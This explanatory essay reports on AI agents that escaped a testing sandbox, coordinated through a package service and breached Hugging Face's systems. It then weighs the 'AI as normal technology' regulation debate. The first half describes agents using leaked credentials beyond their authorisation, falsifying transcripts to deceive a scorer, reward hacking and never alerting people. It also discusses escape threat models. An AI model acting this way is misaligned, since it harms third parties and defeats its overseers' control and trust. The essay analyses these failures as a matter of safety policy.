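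OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, each supposedly alone in a sandbox with no internet access. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

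### From a message board to a break-in

The agents also communicated through the same service. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed it could leave messages there, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and could veto one another's plans, and a single agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

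Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool something that did not exist. (Words such as "expected" describe what the agents wrote and did, and imply nothing about consciousness.)

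The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier attempts at such tests. On 10 July one of them found leaked logins for Hugging Face accounts. Early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. They downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator access to one group of computers.

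At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that had done the most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly sought information about how the scorer worked. In an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 seemed to be mainly seeking this information, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the same records could serve both purposes. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

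The agents' written reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) claim, published in July before the two reports came out, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, but a third, despite having supplied the leaked logins, vetoed the email as social engineering. No agent alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

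The agents also learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, which would show one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

### Who noticed

Staff at OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack:

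| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no intervention |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and staff found that agents had taken it over | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
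| 13 July | Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems | It cut off access, and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the first three rows. The staff who investigated in June had already found that agents were using the package service as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of this in early July.

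Hugging Face had realised that its attacker was an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found that its own agents had been holding Hugging Face's stolen credentials.

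By then there had been a second break-in. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, used them to regain administrator access to the package service, and then took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning, but an alarm is easier to design for an incident that has already happened than for a new one.

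### Other intrusions that nobody ordered

Agents from more than one developer have done similar things. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations. An agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

AISI, the British body that tests AI models, reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described the incidents involving AISI as separate from the one at Hugging Face, so they are additional evidence.

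The 8% comes from runs with safeguards off and internet access on, so it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. A commercial agent booking a hotel has its safeguards on and hasn't been asked to attack anything. With only 122 runs, the true rate even under the test conditions could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Still, ten cases are too many to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a one-off.

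### Testing the argument that a tool has no aims

The incident tests Marc Andreessen's argument that people shouldn't fear AI because it has no goals and its owners control it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside what the company had authorised, and it failed to notice or stop them promptly. OpenAI owned the agents but was not controlling them while they were inside Hugging Face.

This doesn't require the agents to want anything the way people do. A chess program has no desire to win, but it will sacrifice its queen without anyone suggesting the move, because its makers built it to choose moves that lead to winning positions. An opponent who wants to predict its moves needs to know what it selects for, but doesn't need to know what it feels.

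Language models acquire a similar tendency through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes whatever led to high scores more likely. An invented example shows how this can favour a step that nobody asked for. Say that a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task that is impossible to complete as intended:

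- In 950 attempts it stays within the rules, and every attempt scores 0.
- In 50 attempts it searches the surrounding computer system for a shortcut. Five of these find the answer and score 1, and the other 45 score 0.

Following the rules scores 0 on average and searching scores 0.1, so training strengthens the searching even though it fails nine times out of ten. If the grader catches four out of five cheats and gives them 0, the average for searching falls to 0.02, which is still better than following the rules. Training favors following the rules only if each detected cheat scores below -0.25, and even then undetected cheats keep their reward.

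OpenAI found real examples when it reviewed the research model's training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the computer and changed the time directly. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs behind the model.

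But the pursuit of a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Many risked their own tasks to get information for others, and some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail. Other agents told one to sacrifice its run while it still had a large budget for further work, and it agreed. OpenAI thinks the habit of sharing information through improvised channels came from training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. If so, training gave the agents general habits that carried over to situations its designers had not considered. This makes their behaviour harder to predict than if they simply maximised their own scores.

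A system without desires can still find and carry out harmful plans that its owners did not choose, so Andreessen's argument fails even though he may well be right that AI has no desires.

### The case for blaming the circumstances

A sceptic can accept all this and still see the incident as a failure of OpenAI's security. The sandboxes all depended on one shared service, which had serious flaws. The agents also used logins that people had carelessly left on the public internet. They launched part of the attack from a computer rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose technology chief said the customer had left it open to "anyone on the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, files the case under "accidental cyberattacks".

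Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, but it has proved hard to achieve. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service on 6 July, but within two days agents had reached the internet through it again. The state of California alleges that another agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before people stepped in.

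The conditions were also artificial. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, given many of them impossible tasks, and let some work for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI calls the result an "outlier scenario". It reports that agents can be more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they run with the instructions and software its customers use. The experiments behind this figure were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them on its own models.

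The behaviour began outside hacking tests. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files, which it could not open without internet access. After a long search for another way, it tried to break into the package service. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file about proteins posted the first message on a shared board. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April was working for a paying customer, and it also met an obstacle and used a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose. Telling agents to hack probably made the July attack much worse, but agents also look for forbidden ways around obstacles in office work.

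The agents did little damage, which is the sceptic's best point. Hugging Face said that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with security tests, and that its other customers' models and data were unaffected. Many ordinary data thefts do more harm. But the agents could have done much more. One noted that it had a key with which it could delete or restart the machines running Hugging Face's service, and decided not to use it that way because of the "huge ethical risks". Hugging Face was lucky that it did, since the company's defences had not kept the agent from getting the key.

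Finally, people are held responsible for what the agents did. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring the company to remove the danger.

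IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but made only 27 cases public. The larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. Bonta also argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* (roughly, "OpenAI sued over security failings in the development of its AI models").

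If he wins, the law will have established who was responsible, but responsibility is different from control. Holding a dog's owner liable for a bite doesn't make the dog any less dangerous.

### Worms, and what careful users could have done

The closest equivalent on the ordinary internet is a worm, which also spreads without further orders and can escape the control of the person who released it. But a typical worm repeats the methods its author gave it, so defenders who block those methods stop it everywhere. The July agents discovered new flaws, passed them on and changed their approach when something failed. Skilled human hackers do this too, but somebody has to decide to send them. In the July intrusion, no person chose the attack and the software worked out its own methods. That combination is hard to find in ordinary internet use, which makes the intrusion the clearest candidate so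 far for a hazard that differs in kind.

Ordinary precautions would have helped only with the leaked Hugging Face logins. If the owners had kept them private, or cancelled them once they leaked, the agents would have needed another way in. They might have found one, given how many other flaws they discovered. Updates would not have closed those flaws, because they were unknown, and backups don't prevent theft. The customers whose datasets the agents opened could not have protected themselves by distrusting suspicious messages or restricting their own agents, because the attack used neither.

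The two companies controlled the effective precautions. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cancelling stolen credentials and cutting off access. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The events that California alleges took place on 20 September suggest that stopping the agents needs as much attention as alerting staff.

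### From a lost week to permanent loss of control

Some researchers fear that future AI systems could permanently escape human control. The July agents were far from doing that. They ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. They used some outside computers to relay commands and store files, but OpenAI's account gives no indication that they copied a model there. They made little effort to hide from people. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, one agent told the others that its login no longer worked, and another decided to wait until the service recovered.

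A system that escaped permanently would need computers that its operators couldn't switch off, the ability to stay hidden or withstand attempts to remove it, and some tendency to keep going after its task was over. The argument that future systems might have all three starts from how developers correct them. When OpenAI finds a form of cheating, it changes the training so that it no longer earns a reward. That discourages cheating, but it may also favour cheating that the grader can't detect, because the scores look the same either way. The July agents were already working on falsifying their records to deceive an automatic scorer, and a more capable system might try to deceive its human supervisors too.

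The break-in of 19 July adds to this worry. The agents that carried it out did not need to have survived from the earlier attack, because they could use what others had left behind. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that in her personal view the incident is "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". If she is right, a later system could hide its actions so well that nobody would learn of a failure in time to correct it.

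However, getting around a test is far easier than resisting everyone who wants to shut a system down. The agents had a narrow purpose that ended with the test, and no one has shown that training for high scores produces a lasting drive to avoid being switched off. Hugging Face expelled the agents without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI afterwards shut down the research model, locked away its weights and began monitoring agents' reasoning much more widely. Developers who find a weakness in one model can also fix it before they train the next, so an early failure may make a later catastrophe less likely.

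Much of the disagreement is about whether such repairs remove the tendency to cheat or merely teach systems to hide it. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward-seeking tricks it has observed, but this can't settle the question, because the worry is about tricks nobody has observed. The independent investigators couldn't settle it either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the planned repairs would work, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to study these questions after serious incidents, in investigations that could take weeks or months. No such investigation of the July attack appears to have reported by December 2026.

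## Whether AI calls for rules that the internet did not

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI before researchers settle such questions. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI may be too unusual for ordinary rules. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that governments should treat it much as they have treated other powerful technologies, including the internet. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they don't mean that it needs no special caution.

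### What "AI as Normal Technology" claims

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan call AI a normal technology. They also apply the term to electricity and the internet, so it allows for enormous effects. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades because people and organisations change slowly, and they think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

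They hold the companies that build and deploy AI mainly responsible for accidents, and they look to safety regulation where the market doesn't punish carelessness. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. They concede that this didn't happen with social media, because harms are hard to trace to a feed and regulators were slow to act. The disputed chatbot deaths look more like social media harms than like car crashes, because their cause is also hard to trace.

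They accept that people will misuse AI, but they don't think training models to refuse harmful requests can be the main defence, because a harmful request can look just like an honest one. They would put most defences, such as email filters and browser protections, at the later points where the attacker has to act. These defences also need work, since the filter in the German phishing trial missed almost all the phishing emails.

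In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan repeat the search argument when they discuss biological weapons. They write that terrorists' use of chatbots doesn't make bioterror an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk", since the information is already online. The desk trial with biology novices counts against that reasoning. But Kapoor and Narayanan's practical advice, to restrict dangerous materials and equipment, makes sense wherever an attacker got the information.

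They use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, because organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

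The Hugging Face break-in fits part of this account, since OpenAI shut down the research model afterwards. But Kapoor and Narayanan also say that risks arise mainly when companies deploy AI rather than develop it. The break-in happened during a test, so rules that apply only to finished products would not have covered it.

### What the authors have clarified

In September 2025 the two men published a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along", and that "AI as Technology" might have been a more accurate title. They admitted that the harm some people suffered from companion chatbots and flattering models had surprised most observers. Because such effects are hard to predict, the two men want institutions that can respond quickly to both everyday harms and possible catastrophes.

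Narayanan and Kapoor also concede, in a footnote to the guide, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. Both still doubt that self-improvement would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the time organisations need to adapt.

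Narayanan told Persuasion (2026) that individuals, businesses and policymakers should all take AI seriously, after the interviewer objected that a change on the scale of electricity still feels abnormal. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) and called resilience "the most neglected component today" in managing AI risks. They want a good deal of new spending and reform, so someone who thinks existing online habits are enough can't cite them for support.

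### Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls their essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI. He agrees that new technologies normally create bubbles, destroy some jobs and go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up. He also finds that the economy looks much as their theory predicts, with average growth and unemployment below 5%.

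Thompson then asks what happens if they are wrong. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. Thompson thinks the first country to achieve it might gain a lasting advantage in global power.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They report that Thompson considers AI abnormal because its abilities emerge in training and can surprise even its developers. They quote him as saying he can understand a plan for "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products and services" when those products and services are too dangerous. He didn't specify the regulations, and Kapoor and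 Narayanan acknowledge that the measures they criticise are their own guess at what he had in mind.

Both sides accept that nobody can foresee everything a new model will do. Thompson sees this as a reason to let governments stop a release. Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite conclusion, because a government can't aim a restriction at a danger it can't foresee, whereas a hospital with working backups can recover from many kinds of attack.

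### Three precedents from the internet

To support their case, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a bill on bomb-making instructions that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covers only people who knowingly aid a crime with their instructions.

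This precedent shows that legislators can punish people who help a bomber without banning a whole subject. It applies less well to chatbots, which can do more than repeat published instructions. The narrower law also depends on what the person giving the instructions knows, and when a chatbot writes them, there may be no such person except the user. However, a developer can block one dangerous request without removing anything from the web, so a rule about chatbots could restrict much less speech than Feinstein's first draft.

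The second precedent is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. American officials feared that criminals would use it, so they restricted its export, proposed that every product include a way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

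The officials had underestimated how much honest people would need encryption. Regulators could make the same mistake with AI, for instance by denying a small hospital the model it needs to test its own network. But encryption mainly protects its users, while an agent that can carry out a whole attack directly helps attackers. The most capable models are also easier to control at the source than a few lines of code, because training them takes large numbers of specialised chips. That advantage disappears once somebody publishes a model's weights, and Kapoor and Narayanan add that training costs keep falling.

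Their third example is computer worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and distributing updates faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers or the internet in response, though Kapoor and Narayanan admit that government help with cybersecurity might have reduced the harm. The precedent therefore supports investing early in defences rather than doing nothing.

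The defence against worms worked for two reasons that do not apply to an epidemic: a software maker could fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone, and most victims could replace what they had lost.

Other technologies did lead to extraordinary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorism with dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance, and that controlling nuclear weapons has required treaties, inspectors and even military confrontation. They argue that nuclear controls could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. The three internet cases show that early fears can lead to needless restrictions, but because they were chosen as examples, they can't establish how often this happens.

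### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

Kapoor and Narayanan define an extraordinary measure by three marks:

- It is precautionary, meaning it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has occurred.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure doesn't need all three marks to count as extraordinary, but the more it has, the more justification it needs. They rate American export controls on chips as modest, and voluntary testing of models before release as milder still. Licences for new models and bans on open-weight models would be much more extraordinary.

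The marks can be applied to two AI laws. The first, the European Union's AI Act, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that these companies must record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The same article of the Act requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure. The second law, Illinois's SB 315, concerns audits of AI developers.

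| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the 1995 bill | Yes | Yes, anyone who published the information | No |
| Export controls on encryption | Yes | Yes, programmers and honest users | Partly, since officials used arms-export rules |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Mostly, though reports follow an incident | Depends on the hazard | No |
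| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, if audits don't wait for harm | Depends on the hazard | No |

The second mark is difficult to apply because it was designed with misuse in mind. When a fraudster uses a chatbot, its developer is a third party who made a useful tool. But a company whose own agents break into someone else's servers is the party most directly responsible, and requiring it to test and monitor them is no more unfair than requiring it to inspect a boiler. The same law can therefore look ordinary as a defence against loss of control even if it looks extraordinary as a defence against fraud.

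Neither law is the kind of sales ban that Thompson describes. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves recommend that companies report harmful incidents, and they say both camps support audits. They complain that the federal government has done little about either. So a law can be specific to AI without being extraordinary in their sense.

The European reporting duty may also be too weak. The institute warns that it depends on a definition of an incident whose scope is legally uncertain. If an incident had to cause serious harm to count, a company might not have to report an intrusion that did little damage, even one that revealed a dangerous tendency in the company's agents.

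These laws go beyond the American approach to the early internet. According to the policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, the United States never created a "Federal Computer Commission" and relied on existing laws and agencies. Europe, by contrast, has since written special laws for online platforms and personal data. Whether AI is getting rules that the internet didn't therefore depends partly on whether one looks at the United States or Europe.

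Kapoor and Narayanan worry that restrictions would keep growing, because each new model would give governments a reason to demand more control. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop. The request is reasonable, and supporters can meet it. For example, a legislature could allow a restriction only after a model failed a specified test, and make it expire after six months unless renewed.

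### The case that AI is abnormal

The fullest reply to the original essay is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and colleagues. They expect recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and argue that AI is already spreading faster than Kapoor and Narayanan think. A hospital may take years to approve an official AI system, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones, and in one survey 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. The guide of September 2025 replies that most use is mundane, which such figures don't show. In 2024 only about 12% of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

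The two surveys evidently asked different questions. But average use matters less for choosing rules than it does for the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a criminal can adopt a new model in a day, and one careless test was enough for agents to attack Hugging Face.

Alexander and colleagues also criticize the concept of speculative risk. Kapoor and Narayanan call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could show that. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out a collision. They consider nuclear war different because no observation can settle in advance whether it will happen. Alexander and colleagues reply that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050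 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%.

They recall that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the risk of a pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. They think people who are very unsure whether something is dangerous shouldn't act as if they were certain it was safe.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a better argument, which is that comparing costs and benefits can't settle the question when experts disagree widely about the chance of disaster. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The restriction is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. When some experts put the chance at 10% and others at 0.01%, the restriction is worthwhile by the first estimate but not by the second. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of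 a belief that reasonable people reject.

Their argument is much weaker against measures that restrict nobody. A government can pay for better hospital security or disease monitoring without first settling how likely a catastrophe is, and these measures also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics.

Alexander and colleagues doubt that these defences would be enough against a far more capable AI. They compare the defences to a browser's secure connection, which stops common thieves but not a determined intelligence service. Besides using computer security, spy agencies try to make sure that their staff are loyal. Similarly, developers would have to make sure that an AI system isn't working against them. If the attacker's AI and the defender's AI were both misaligned, neither could be used as a defence.

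This argument is persuasive if such systems are coming, but the two sides disagree about whether they are. For current systems, they agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both support transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports and international cooperation. Alexander and colleagues describe Kapoor and Narayanan as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

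### Resilience, and the example of DNA orders

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer it to nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, which fails if one company leaks a model or someone finds a cheaper way to train one. Even if the barrier holds, they think open-weight models will catch up with the restricted ones within a few months.

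One measure they recommend is better screening of DNA orders. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, an employee investigates before the order is shipped. The check works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, so it can stop someone whom a model's safeguards failed to stop or who never used a model.

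When screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen orders. Even if the companies that do screen fill 90% of orders, his chance of being stopped is therefore lower than 90%. Only a requirement for every seller can close this gap.

Under a 2024 White House framework, scientists with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, but private buyers without such funding would not. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and that deadline passed without a replacement.

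Mandatory screening would also have two of the three marks of an extraordinary measure. It is precautionary, and it burdens DNA companies and scientists who have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience doesn't burden AI companies, which is true, but it does burden others. The better argument for screening is that the burden is small and comes at a step that many attackers can't avoid. That argument compares burdens with benefits, and the same test could justify some duties for AI developers.

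Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the slow progress on resilience to the number of people who have to cooperate. Legislators must provide money, agencies must work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities must improve their own defences. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with far less effort. The difficulty of coordinating so many people also weakens the case for relying on resilience alone, because a defence that will take five years to build doesn't protect anyone from a model that appears next spring. A temporary restriction could cover part of the gap, provided governments use the time to build the defences.

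### What insurance exclusions show

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy terms for American insurers, has allowed them to exclude losses involving generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people. The wording is optional, so its availability doesn't show how many policies contain it. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted its own broad AI exclusion for several kinds of professional cover.

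Insurers exclude some risks merely because they are hard to price or likely to strike many customers at once, so an exclusion for AI does not prove that AI is unusually dangerous. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected cost is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will rarely pay more than $20 million. If the losses instead come from one AI model that fails for every customer at once, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion in one year out of 100, on average. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn that many products built on one model share its flaws.

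Insurers did something similar with the internet in 2014, when the American industry introduced standard wording that excluded data breaches from general liability policies. Many companies now buy separate cyber insurance. Insurers don't only exclude new risks, since ordinary American home insurance also excludes floods. The AI exclusions show that insurers consider AI losses uncertain or likely to occur together, but not that those losses will be larger than the ones the internet brought.

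If a business lets an AI agent handle its customers' data and the agent deletes or leaks it, the business's general insurance policy may not pay. A cyber policy may or may not cover an accident that involved no attacker. The owner should ask the insurer about both policies before connecting the agent.
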